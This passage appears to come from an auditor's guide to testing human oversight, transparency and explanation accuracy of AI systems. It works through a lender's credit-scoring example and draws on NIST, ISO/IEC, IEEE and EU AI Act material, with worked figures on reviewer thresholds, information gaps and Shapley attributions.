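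Suppose the lender ran such a test when it had 150 borderline files a day, using 50 wrongful refusals and 50 sound ones. The reviewers passed comfortably, catching 44 of the wrongful refusals (88%) and reversing four of the sound ones (8%). Since then, the daily load has risen from 50 files per reviewer to about 133, and nobody has repeated the test. The lender therefore fails the criterion, and the auditor doesn't have to prove that the reviewers have got worse.

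Chance will affect the result if the lender repeats the test. If all 50 wrongful refusals are equally hard to spot, a team that would catch 80% of such files in the long run has about a 42% chance of catching fewer than 40 in the test, and a team that would catch 70% has about an 8% chance of catching 40 or more.

The lender and the auditor can allow for this by agreeing on three possible results. Forty or more is a pass. Thirty-four or fewer is a failure, since a team that meets the 80% standard would score that low only about 3% of the time. A result in between means testing more files.

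### Why management agrees the threshold first

If the reviewers caught 38 of 50 and nobody had set a threshold beforehand, the head of lending would probably find 76% reasonable, while an auditor who had expected trouble might insist on 80%. Neither could show that the result hadn't influenced their choice of threshold.

Setting the threshold also means deciding how many people the lender is prepared to refuse wrongly in return for quicker and cheaper reviews. That decision belongs to the people who answer for the lender's risks. NIST's Playbook lists declaring risk tolerances among the actions management can take. An auditor can calculate the effects of each threshold, but shouldn't choose the tolerance.

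Management could choose a very easy threshold. If the board were satisfied with reviewers catching 20% of wrongful refusals, it would be accepting 16 uncaught refusals a day, or 4,000 in a year of 250 working days. The IIA's standards require internal auditors to use the board's criteria only if they are adequate, so the auditor can object. It would help to tell the board that 4,000 people a year would be affected, because the percentage alone doesn't show this.

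Applicants have no vote on the lender's risk tolerance. Under Measure 1.3, organisations consult affected communities about assessments only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so those who accept the risk also decide whether to consult the people affected. The lender's auditor can at least ask whether the board considered complaints from refused applicants before it set its risk tolerance figure.

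### The Playbook, the profiles and AI 800-4

The Playbook is voluntary, like the framework. Besides suggested actions, it has questions that organisations can answer in their documents, and an auditor can turn these into a list of records to request. One question that appears under several subcategories is how the organisation assesses whether staff have the skills, training, resources and knowledge to do their work. Time is arguably a resource, so the auditor has reason to ask how the lender decided that three reviewers were enough.

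NIST also writes profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile, released in July 2024, covers the distinctive risks of generative AI and proposes actions to manage them, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It is more relevant to the language model that writes the lender's refusal letters than to the scoring model. One risk it covers is confabulation, in which a model confidently produces false content, such as a letter that cites a missed payment when the applicant never missed one. The profile doesn't yet cover the whole framework. NIST says it will add more subcategories, risks and actions in future revisions, in a passage reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*.

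A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note from April, sets out what NIST wants the profile to address, including explainability, fail-safe operation and practical steps that organisations can measure. One example is a compliance monitoring system that keeps a human in the loop. The US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so the finished profile could matter to a lender. The profile has no criteria yet, and NIST is still recruiting people to comment on it.

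NIST has also studied what happens after an organisation starts using a system. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, drew on 87 papers and three workshops. They sort monitoring into six kinds:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service and its infrastructure hold up
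- human factors: how people and the system interact
- security: whether attackers could exploit or misuse it
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules
- large-scale impacts: what it does to people and society more widely

The list is useful for checking a monitoring report. Suppose the manager responsible for the 1,600 automatic decisions receives a monthly page showing the model's uptime, response times and number of scores produced. This is operational monitoring, and the manager couldn't tell from it that the model had begun refusing the wrong people.

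Human factors had the widest range of problems and took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors monitoring may be relatively underexplored. Workshop participants also described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, difficulty setting baselines and thresholds, and a shortage of reliable answers to check a system's output against. This last problem is acute for the lender, which eventually learns whether its borrowers repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have. The test for Map 3.5 therefore relies on the judgement of senior officers.

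Participants also raised Goodhart's law, roughly the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people are pressured to meet it. The lender's 80% threshold is vulnerable to this. If the test files always involve applicants with short credit histories, reviewers will learn to reverse those refusals and may pay less attention to other cases.

AI 800-4 focuses particularly on generative AI and describes problems more than solutions, so it isn't a source of criteria. An auditor can use it to explain to the board why the lender had to set its own threshold.

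### Citing a framework under revision

In its AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST (2026) listed the revision among its tasks in a March briefing. NIST's website describes the new version as in progress and still offers version 1.0 for download.

These deletions could affect an audit of human oversight. Govern 3.2, the subcategory on roles in oversight, doesn't mention diversity, but it belongs to a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST removes or rewrites that category, it may have to move or renumber Govern 3.2. A checklist that cites only "Govern 3.2" could then refer to a different outcome or to nothing.

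NIST is also changing its vocabulary. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs the agency to use the term "super intelligence", according to NIST's *Super intelligence* page. The centre behind AI 800-4 now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft on attacks against machine learning as an "SI report", numbered SP 2400-102 in a new series. An auditor who searches only for "AI" could miss relevant publications.

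News reports about the AI RMF can be wrong, so auditors still need to check with NIST. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a new version in some detail, but NIST hasn't published one.

The audit file should identify the source exactly, for example "NIST AI 100-1, version 1.0, January 2023, Map 3.5", and quote the subcategory. The Playbook is a set of web pages that NIST can change, so the auditor should save a dated copy of any page used.

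If a new version appears during the audit, the auditor keeps to the criteria that the lender accepted and notes any change that would have affected the result. The lender agreed to a criterion in its own words, and that criterion stays in force even if NIST changes or removes Map 3.5. A legal defence such as the one in Texas, however, depends on the latest version of the Generative AI Profile.

### The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

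NIST publishes a crosswalk, a table that matches each subcategory with parts of ISO/IEC 42001. A lender that has prepared for certification might hope to use the table to show that it has also achieved NIST's outcomes.

NIST based the crosswalk on the final draft of the ISO/IEC standard, so an auditor should check each reference against the published text. Some labels are clearly wrong. The crosswalk labels B.3.2 "AI roles and responsibilities" in one place and "Management review inputs" in another. B.2.2, which is about AI policy, also appears as "Customers". These errors are easy to correct, but several of the matches are only approximate even with the right labels.

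| NIST outcome | What the crosswalk matches it with | What the match misses |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6: an inventory of AI systems | Documentation of resources, such as data, tools, computing and staff | A record of what a system uses isn't a list of all the systems |
| Map 3.5: processes for human oversight | Development processes, technical documentation and information for users | The guidance on reviewers in B.9.3 |
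| Measure 2.9: an explained model | Data provenance, deployment, technical documentation and information for users | Knowing where data came from doesn't explain a score |
| Measure 3.3: reporting problems and appealing outcomes | Information for users, external reporting and communication of incidents | A person can report a problem without being able to appeal |
| Manage 2.4: switching a system off | Intended use, information for users, technical documentation and development processes | Instructions for stopping a system don't give anyone the authority to do it |

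NIST's match for Map 3.5, the outcome on oversight processes, is particularly unhelpful to the lender. It leaves out B.9.3, which has the fullest passage on human oversight in ISO/IEC 42001 and which NIST matches with Govern 3.2 and Map 2.2. The first item it lists, B.6.1.3, concerns the design and development of AI systems. Because the lender buys its models, it may have a good reason to exclude the corresponding control. It would then have only two items left, both about documents.

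The crosswalk also doesn't indicate how close each match is. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) compares the AI RMF with a different set of controls. It records whether a NIST item falls entirely within a control or only overlaps with it, and rates the strength of the match. An auditor could add a similar column to NIST's table before relying on it.

Even a close match wouldn't prove that an organisation meeting one document also meets the other. Most of the matches are with Annex B, whose guidance a certified organisation may replace with its own approach. The two documents can also give opposite results on the same facts. Suppose the lender uses the scoring model as the manual prescribes, but nobody has the authority to stop it. The lender could conform to the ISO/IEC control on intended use and still fall short of Manage 2.4. If it then gave someone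 that authority, but began scoring small businesses with a model meant only for consumers, it could have everything in place for Manage 2.4 and no longer conform to the control.

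## Testing whether the right information is recorded and reaches people

At the lender, nobody has told the reviewers about the provider's manual, and the website gives applicants one sentence about scoring. Those two failures were easy to find, but to look for others, an auditor needs a list of what there is to know about an AI system and a way to decide who needs each item. ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy, is the most detailed list available.

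### Four levels of information

The ISO/IEC taxonomy is a systematic classification of "information elements", arranged on four levels. Each element is one kind of fact about an AI system, such as its intended purpose or the origin of its training data.

| Level | Main elements | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental effects | How an applicant can challenge a refusal |
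| System | Purposes, capabilities and limitations; recommended and precluded uses; governance and risk management; inputs, outputs and logs; human factors; access to internal parts; tests and performance | Scores are unreliable for people with less than a year of credit history |
| Model | Type of technology, features taken from the input, algorithm, how the developer built it, data used, how often its results are correct | Which facts about an applicant affect the score |
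| Dataset | Provenance, properties, domain, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | Which years the repayment records cover |

The scoring model turns facts about an applicant into a number. The system also includes the screen where a reviewer sees that number and the log that records it. Datasets have their own level because several systems can use the same dataset.

ISO/IEC let the documents for one system refer to those for another. Suppose the vendor of the lender's letter-writing tool built it on another company's general-purpose model. The vendor can write its own system-level documents, which might list the kinds of letter the tool shouldn't write, and refer to the model developer's documents for information about the model. It can leave out the developer's advice on uses unrelated to letters. An auditor may have to follow these references from the lender to the vendor and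 then to the developer, so checking early that each one leads to a real document can help.

Stakeholders need different elements because a customer wants to know whether a system suits their situation, while an auditor wants to know whether it conforms to requirements. One annex gives example roles and another gives example templates, but both are informative, meaning they contain no requirements.

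### A taxonomy with no minimum

An organisation doesn't have to disclose any particular number of these elements. ISO/IEC describe them as useful to consider in at least some cases, and accept several reasons for leaving one out:

- Disclosure may be inappropriate. Source code can be proprietary, a contract can forbid naming who funded a dataset, and publishing what data labellers earned can invade their privacy.
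- The element may not exist for that type of system. A model that reads images may have no language variety to report.
- The work behind it may be impossible. Nobody can compare a new kind of system with alternatives that don't exist.
- Disclosure may do more harm than good, or break a law or contract.

Under ISO/IEC 12792, an organisation can weigh the costs and benefits of each element and choose the level of transparency it considers right for its own use. A vendor could therefore disclose three elements and truthfully claim to have used the standard. The auditor can cite the standard for what an element means, but needs a law, a contract or the lender's own policy to show that someone should have received the information.

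The standard is also less strict about delivery than its definition suggests. In the introduction, stakeholders "receive" relevant information, but under clause 5.4 it is enough to make appropriate information available to them. The lender could use that clause to defend leaving the manual in a folder. To test whether stakeholders receive the information, the auditor has to write that requirement into the criterion.

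Serwano, a consultant at the British standards body, calls the draft standard a starting point in the post *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792* and notes that it doesn't cover how society and the environment affect a system's performance. The published version also leaves out a detailed analysis of this. The omission is serious for a lender because fewer people with a score of 540 may repay in a recession, even though neither the model nor its documents have changed.

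CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard unchanged in 2025. However, Estonia's standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation for it, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO and IEC intend it as a basis for industry-specific standards. For example, a lenders' association could use it to agree on the minimum that every vendor of scoring models must disclose.

### NIST's templates for public documents

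NIST has begun writing templates for some of the same information. In its Zero Drafts project, NIST collects suggestions from interested people and turns them into a thorough preliminary draft, which a standards body can develop through its usual process. NIST aims to produce standards faster and involve people who don't normally sit on committees.

The project's first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026 and proposes one template for datasets and one for models. NIST asked for comments by 16 September and plans to submit the finished text to the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC's work on AI. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the templates could particularly help organisations that can't afford to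 develop their own.

Each template consists of broad fields. A "profile" adapts a template to a particular use by adding more detailed fields or making some fields stricter. The draft includes a default profile for each template. The designations for models are as follows.

| Field | Basic template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
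| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The basic dataset template also has only one required field, again for identifying descriptors. A vendor could conform to either template with a document that only identified the model or dataset. The default dataset profile also requires information on the dataset's contents and how it was built.

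The scoring company's warning about short credit histories would belong in the limitations field. The default model profile recommends, but does not require, that field when the provider knows of likely uses for which the model is technically unsuited. The company could therefore leave the warning out and still claim conformity, so the auditor needs to read the document itself and find out whether the company claims to follow the basic template or a profile.

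Anyone may write a profile that makes an optional field compulsory. The lender could write one for credit scoring that requires error rates for people with short credit histories, and include it in the next contract. This is probably the best use of the draft for an organisation that buys its AI.

In their draft, Amironesei and Dunietz also give advice on quality that an auditor could turn into criteria. They recommend that documents be correct, up to date, easy to find and easy for their audience to understand, and that they concentrate on information readers will want to act on. They also recommend asking readers whether the documents work for them.

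### The missing system level

NIST's draft covers datasets and models but not whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practices for systems are less mature and that there is little literature to base a standard on. They define a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes even the filters that companies often supply with a model to check its output.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, had already objected to this exclusion when commenting on an earlier outline. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the group argued many of AI's most serious risks come from how components interact, including user interfaces and parts from other companies. The group had found several research frameworks for documenting systems. It wanted NIST to commit to covering the subject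 later if it still wouldn't include it. The July draft leaves the subject to "future work", which only partly meets that request.

The objection is strong in the lender's case. One model produces the score, another writes the letter, and three people work between them. Each vendor could fill in every field of NIST's default model profile, and still nobody would have described how a score becomes a reason in a letter or what a reviewer sees on the screen. ISO/IEC 12792 has places for this information at its system level, under human factors and system decomposition. An auditor who used only the NIST templates would miss much of the information that human oversight depends on, even if NIST is right that it is too early to standardise the details.

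### Graded levels and a legal duty

IEEE 7001-2021, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, is a standard from the engineers' association IEEE. It has separate transparency scales for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

For users, level 1 means documentation such as a manual with example situations, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask the system to explain what it has just done. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. A level 5 system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

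These levels are easier to test than a general call for transparency. The scoring company might claim level 1 because it wrote a manual, but the lender's reviewers are effectively at level 0 because nobody has given them the manual. The organisation still has to decide which level it needs. A higher level isn't always better, since a reviewer with three minutes per file could spend most of that time reading a level 5 commentary.

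Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum. It requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the human oversight measures. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret logs.

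The provider gives performance figures for particular groups of people, and information about training data, only "when appropriate", though these are among the items that would help the lender most. A vendor and an auditor could easily disagree about what that means for applicants with short credit histories. The article doesn't apply to credit scoring yet, so for now the lender has to rely on its contract.

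Article 13 of the Act requires that "deployers" be able to interpret a system's output, although *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) says "users" in its summary. Applicants aren't deployers, so even perfect instructions might never reach them.

### The European drafts on transparency and logging

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging, transparency and human oversight as separate subjects for which the Commission has requested standards. CEN and CENELEC now have a separate draft for each, but the numbering is confusing.

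An auditor who cites prEN 18229-2 should give its title and date as well as its number, because older references to that draft are about accuracy. DIN had registered it as a project on accuracy and robustness, but StandICT.eu lists it as "Part 2: Transparency". Transparency was still in the title of the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, when Serbia's standards body listed that draft in March 2026, and has since moved to prEN 18229-2.

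Part 1, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and now deals only with logging. Its page headers have the wrong number, prEN 18226-1, which is another reason to record the title. Under the draft, a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after sale. They must also help deployers monitor how it operates.

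The definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. If the lender's process requires a reviewer to open a file before a refusal, a refusal without that step could count as an event, but the definition alone doesn't require the scoring company to log it. Only the draft's part on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a specific heading for the people involved in review.

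The provider must also decide how traceable the system needs to be, based partly on the harm it could cause, including interference with fundamental rights. If a harm is irreversible, the provider has to ensure that logs last long enough for somebody to identify the harm and find its cause. Whether a harm is reversible can be disputed. A wrongly refused loan applicant may lose a house because the money didn't arrive in time, but a vendor might call the harm reversible because the applicant can apply again. The auditor should ask whether the vendor treated the harm as reversible and how long it keeps logs as a result.

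Logs mainly serve providers, deployers and authorities. Auditors can use them to find out what happened, but applicants don't see them, so a lender could keep excellent logs and still tell applicants nothing.

### Building the information matrix

An information matrix is a table that records which elements each group of people needs and whether they have them. The auditor starts by listing the people, who at the lender are the reviewers, the applicants, the head of lending, the manager who monitors the 1,600 automatic decisions, and the compliance staff.

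The next step is to choose elements for each of them. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which uses a loan risk assessor as one of its examples, argues that people in different roles need to know different things about the same system. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) defines the "legitimate questions" of a role as what people in that role need to know to meet their responsibilities. The auditor can write down these questions first and then look for the elements in the taxonomy that answer them, instead of asking whether each element sounds useful.

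| Person | Question | Element | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Which scores should I distrust? | Functional limitations | System |
| Reviewer | What has the score already taken into account? | Features taken from the input | Model |
| Applicant | What information about me did you use? | Production data | System |
| Applicant | What can I do if the decision is wrong? | Consumer needs | Context |
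| Head of lending | Do the people in the training data resemble our customers? | Data properties, biases and limitations | Dataset |
| Manager of automatic decisions | Is the model still working as it should? | Runtime measurements | System |

The auditor shouldn't write all the questions alone, because three reviewers and a few recently refused applicants will probably think of some that no manager would. Asking what a person would do differently with the answer also helps. A reviewer who learned what hardware the vendor used to train the model would do nothing differently, so this element stays off the reviewer's list.

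Neither vendor alone can answer a question like "Did the reason in my letter affect my score?", because it involves both models and the lender's own process. The auditor should keep such a question in the matrix and mark the answer as missing, even though there is no document to request that would answer it.

For each element, the auditor then makes three checks.

To check that a document exists, the auditor asks for it, along with its date and the name of the person responsible for it. A manager's assurance that the vendor has the document isn't enough.

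To test whether a document is accurate, the auditor compares it with the system. If the manual describes one version of the model and the log shows another, the auditor needs to check everything in the manual again. To check a list of inputs in the manual, the auditor can compare it with the data that the lender sends for ten applications.

To test whether the information reaches reviewers, the auditor asks each one separately to find it while working on a file. For applicants, the auditor fills in an application on a phone and records everything that appears, then reads a sample of letters. Timing also matters, because a warning is too late if a reviewer reads it a week after refusing somebody.

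An email to all staff proves only that somebody sent the information. Staff may not have read or understood it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes measures of whether information gives users an adequate understanding of a system's limitations and whether it is sufficient for meaningful review or for contesting a decision. The second measure is a good final check on the matrix, because a complete list can still give an applicant too little information to challenge a refusal.

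### Forty elements at the lender

Suppose the auditor makes a matrix for the scoring system and finds that applicants and people at the lender need 40 elements. The lender holds 28, and the vendor withholds the other 12.

| Level | Needed | Held by the lender | Withheld by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| System | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Model | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Dataset | 11 | 2 | 9 |
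| Total | 40 | 28 | 12 |

The other two checks change the initial impression that the lender has 70% of what it needs and that the problem is the vendor's secrecy about data.

The logs show that the lender has been running version 4 of the model since June, but its manual is for version 3. The vendor sends the new manual on request, and it shows that three of the 28 elements are out of date. Another 11 are accurate but don't reach everyone who needs them. Reviewers lack eight of these and applicants lack four, including the warning about short credit histories, which both groups lack. Only 14 of the 40 elements are accurate and reach everyone who needs them.

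The lender could double that number to 28 without obtaining any confidential information from the vendor. It would have to circulate the new manual, show reviewers the relevant pages, and rewrite its website and letters. Applicants are missing four elements, all of which the lender already knows: what information about them it sends to the model, the warning about short credit histories, the fact that a person reviews only borderline applications, and how to challenge a refusal.

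The vendor's 12 gaps vary a great deal in importance.

| Withheld element | Level | Who needs it, besides managers |
|---|---|---|
| How the vendor tested the system before selling it | System | Nobody |
| Error rates for people with short credit histories | Model | Reviewers |
| Which facts about an applicant affect the score | Model | Reviewers and applicants |
| Which lenders supplied the records | Dataset | Nobody |
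| Which years the records cover | Dataset | Nobody |
| How many records there are | Dataset | Nobody |
| What share comes from people with short credit histories | Dataset | Reviewers |
| Known biases and gaps | Dataset | Reviewers |
| Whether the records include people whom lenders refused | Dataset | Nobody |
| How the vendor defined a default | Dataset | Nobody |
| How the vendor dealt with missing entries | Dataset | Nobody |
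| When the vendor last updated the data | Dataset | Nobody |

Four of the gaps affect reviewers, and only one affects applicants directly. Nine of the 12 are about datasets, but the two at the model level probably do more damage to individual decisions. The lender sends the vendor 30 facts about each applicant, and the vendor won't say which ones affect the score. A reviewer who sees a missed payment in the file therefore can't tell whether the score already reflects it, and may count it against the applicant twice. The applicant can't tell which mistakes in the records are worth correcting. It is also doubtful that the letter-writing model has the information it needs to give the reason for a refusal.

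The dataset gaps matter more to the head of lending, who has to decide whether to use the model at all. If the records contain only people who received loans, the model was trained without data on how people refused by other lenders would have repaid. That fact is of little use to a single applicant but could be very useful to a consumer body that suspects the model of treating a whole group unfairly. The table would therefore look different if the lender counted such bodies among those it owes information.

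The percentage is therefore a poor summary. If the vendor disclosed eight of the dataset elements but withheld the error rates and the list of facts, the lender would hold 36 of 40, or 90%, yet its reviewers might be hardly better off.

The auditor can't report the 12 gaps as nonconformities with ISO/IEC 12792, because the standard doesn't require anyone to disclose the missing information. The auditor can report the undelivered warning as a finding, because the lender agreed to a criterion that every reviewer has received it. If the lender also claims conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, that standard's controls on information for users are a second basis for the finding. For the remaining gaps, the auditor can report what is missing, who needs it, and what the contract allows the lender to demand.

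### Secrecy and access under confidentiality

The vendor may have good reasons for withholding some of this. It spent money collecting the records, and competitors could use the details to copy its work. The lenders that supplied the records may have required secrecy. Detailed descriptions of a dataset can also reveal something about the people in it, as Amironesei and Dunietz point out. Test results that help a customer judge a model can also help an attacker misuse it. For example, a fraudster who knew exactly how each fact changed the score could invent an applicant who would pass.

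But these reasons don't apply equally to all 12 elements. The names of the lenders that supplied the records are commercially sensitive, and the reviewers don't need them. A competitor would learn very little about how to build the model from an error rate for people with short credit histories, though disclosing it might embarrass the vendor. A list of the facts that affect the score is much less useful to a fraudster than the exact weights. The auditor should ask the vendor to justify each refusal separately by explaining who could do what harm with the information, since calling it proprietary doesn't explain this.

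Often the vendor can also disclose part of an element. In NIST's default model profile, Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that a developer who can't publicly disclose a training dataset still describe the characteristics readers are likely to need. But they add that the description need only go as far as the provider's objectives allow, so a reluctant vendor can leave out a lot.

A vendor can share information in confidence instead of publishing it or keeping it secret. NIST's draft is about public documents, but NIST expects customers, partners and regulators to receive fuller versions, and the draft mentions tiered access as one way to distribute them. The vendor might give the lender's reviewers the error rates and the list of facts for internal use, and let an independent specialist read the other ten elements under a confidentiality agreement. The specialist would then tell the lender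 whether the data suits its customers, without passing on the details.

How useful this is depends on the terms of the agreement. The specialist should be free to name the documents they read, with versions and dates, and to report an unfavourable conclusion. The vendor may check the report for trade secrets, but shouldn't be able to change the conclusion. A second auditor should be able to see the same documents under the same terms, or nobody can verify the evidence. The agreement also needs an exception for anything the law requires the specialist or the lender to report.

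Confidential access fills in the specialist's column of the matrix but doesn't change the reviewers' column. If the specialist learns that the data includes hardly any self-employed people, the reviewers still don't know to be careful with those applicants' scores. The lender should ask the vendor to approve a short warning for reviewers, such as "The model's data includes very few self-employed applicants." The warning reveals almost nothing about how the vendor built its dataset, and reviewers can use it on the next file.

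Applicants gain the least from the arrangement. They have to trust a conclusion based on documents they can't see, from a specialist they didn't choose and the lender probably paid. A plain account of what information the lender used and how to challenge the decision is more useful to them, and the lender can provide it despite the vendor's secrecy.

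## Testing whether explanations are accurate and understood

An information matrix suits facts that are the same for every applicant, such as which records the lender sends to the scoring company. The reasons for a refusal vary by applicant, so the auditor can't check them against a manual. The auditor has to compare each refusal letter with what the scoring model did in that case, and then find out whether the applicant understands it.

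### Four principles and a test for each

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021, NIST IR 8312) proposes four principles for systems that need to be explainable. An auditor can turn each one into a test.

| Principle | Meaning | Test at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | Draw refusals at random and check that each has a letter with a specific reason |
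| Meaningful | The intended audience understands the explanation | Ask readers which change would have helped the applicant most |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output | Change the fact given as the reason, score the application again and compare |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions it was built for, and when it is confident enough | Submit applications that the model can't score reliably and see whether anyone gets a warning |

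The auditor added the word "specific" to the first test. Phillips and colleagues set no quality standard for the explanation principle, so "You did not meet our lending criteria" would arguably satisfy it.

For the second test, the auditor can borrow a research method in which people predict how a system's output would change if the input changed. Suppose 40 volunteers each read a refusal letter and choose which of four changes would have raised the score most. Twenty read the real letter, and 20 read a version without the reason. If 14 people in the first group choose the change that the letter implies, and only five in the second group do, which is what guessing would produce, the stated reason helps readers understand what would have raised the score.

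Readers may correctly understand a letter that is wrong, so the auditor should mark the answers a second time, against the model instead of the letter. If the change that the 14 people chose would have helped most in only ten cases, the letter misled the other four people, even if it was clear. Asking readers to rate the letter's clarity is cheaper but would miss this. Longer letters aren't necessarily better. In one experiment that Phillips and colleagues review, people predicted a model's outputs better when they had less information about it, perhaps because the fuller version overloaded them.

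The accuracy of an explanation is also separate from the accuracy of the decision. The lender can give a false reason for a correct refusal, or truthfully explain how it came to refuse someone by mistake.

The scoring model would probably fail the test of knowledge limits, because it scores people with short credit histories the same way as everyone else, and the warning about them appears only in the manual. Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to evaluate this principle, so the auditor has to design the test. Ten applications with short credit histories and ten with long ones would be enough to show whether a warning appears for the first group and not the second. The lender could pass without changing the model by adding a rule that displays the warning on the reviewer's screen.

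The NIST report sets no pass mark for whether explanations are accurate or understood. Phillips and colleagues expect that measures of accuracy may not be universal, and say the principles do not cover how people use a system during deployment. An auditor who applies the principles to a deployer is therefore extending them, and should first agree the tests and thresholds with the lender.

People's explanations need testing too. After reviewing research on how people explain their own judgements, Phillips and colleagues conclude that these explanations are largely unreliable. The lender's reviewers record a reason when they overturn a refusal, and an auditor should test those reasons as well as the model's.

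### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 adds

ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition of TS 6254, its technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. It contains guidance on choosing and evaluating explanation methods over a system's life, but it doesn't set a pass mark either.

Its first contribution is a set of objectives for different stakeholders, including developers, users, auditors, regulators and the people a system makes decisions about. A developer might want to find the cause of an error. A user, such as the lender's reviewer, might want to know how far to rely on a score or how to justify a decision to somebody else. An explanation is more useful to an applicant when it covers things they can understand and control. An auditor can therefore ask the lender what each explanation is for before judging its quality.

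ISO/IEC also classify the methods, by the audience's expertise, the depth and form of the explanation, and the technical approach. There are four broad approaches:

- Empirical analysis studies a model's results over many cases, for example its errors for people with short credit histories.
- Post hoc interpretation analyses a model after its developers have trained it.
- Inherently interpretable components have a logic that people can read directly, as in a short scorecard.
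- Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanation into the design, for example by making the system produce reasons along with its answer.

For an audit, the definitions matter more than the classification. ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a justification, which would be enough to support that decision whether or not it affected it. An explanation can give either. Suppose a model gives an applicant a low score because of high card debt, and the applicant has also missed six payments, which would be enough to refuse anyone. A letter citing the missed payments would meet the ISO/IEC definition of an explanation but fail NIST's principle of explanation accuracy.

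ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user can put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to a system's inner workings. That may be sensible for a film recommendation, but for a refused loan an auditor should require a rationale and use that word in the criterion.

### Shapley values in a three-fact example

To check a rationale, the auditor needs to find out which facts moved the score. Attribution methods do this by giving each fact a share of the result. Many work without access to the model's internals, as long as someone can submit inputs and read the outputs, so a specialist could use them on the lender's model even though the vendor won't say which facts matter.

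One common method uses Shapley values, a game theory technique for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose one applicant scores 540 and a typical approved applicant scores 645. The first applicant differs from the typical one in three ways, having missed payments, high card debt and a short credit history. The method divides the 105-point gap among these three differences.

The specialist starts with the approved applicant's file and replaces its facts one at a time with the refused applicant's. Suppose missed payments always lower the score by 45 points. High card debt alone lowers it by 20 and a short history alone has no effect, but the two together lower it by a further 40. The shares attributed to card debt and short history then depend on which the specialist replaces first.

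| Order of replacement | Missed payments | Card debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, debt, history | 45 | 20 | 40 |
| Payments, history, debt | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| Debt, payments, history | 45 | 20 | 40 |
| Debt, history, payments | 45 | 20 | 40 |
| History, payments, debt | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| History, debt, payments | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 40 | 20 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. They add up to 105, so they account for the whole gap, and missed payments contribute the most.

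### Why two methods disagree

Suppose a second specialist starts with the refused applicant's file and changes one fact at a time, restoring it before changing the next. The score rises by 45 without the missed payments, by 40 with a longer history, and by 60 without the high card debt, because that also removes the joint penalty. By this method, card debt is the main reason for the refusal.

Both specialists calculated correctly. Shapley values split the joint penalty between card debt and history, while the second method counts it in full for each, so its figures add up to 145. The Shapley result shows how to share out the gap, and the second method shows which single change would have helped most. An applicant who wants to borrow next year probably cares more about that change.

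But correcting one fact at a time can also give badly wrong results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a penalty that applies if either of two facts is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so the method attributes the penalty to neither. An auditor who relied on this method alone could mark a truthful letter as false.

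Methods also disagree on real data. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this problem and found that practitioners had no principled, well-established way to resolve it. The study compared six methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation was below 0.5 between methods that are widely treated as interchangeable. (A correlation of 1 means two methods rank the facts in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.) The 2026 paper also says that many of these methods compute different quantities, so agreement would be surprising. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and group the facts in the same way.

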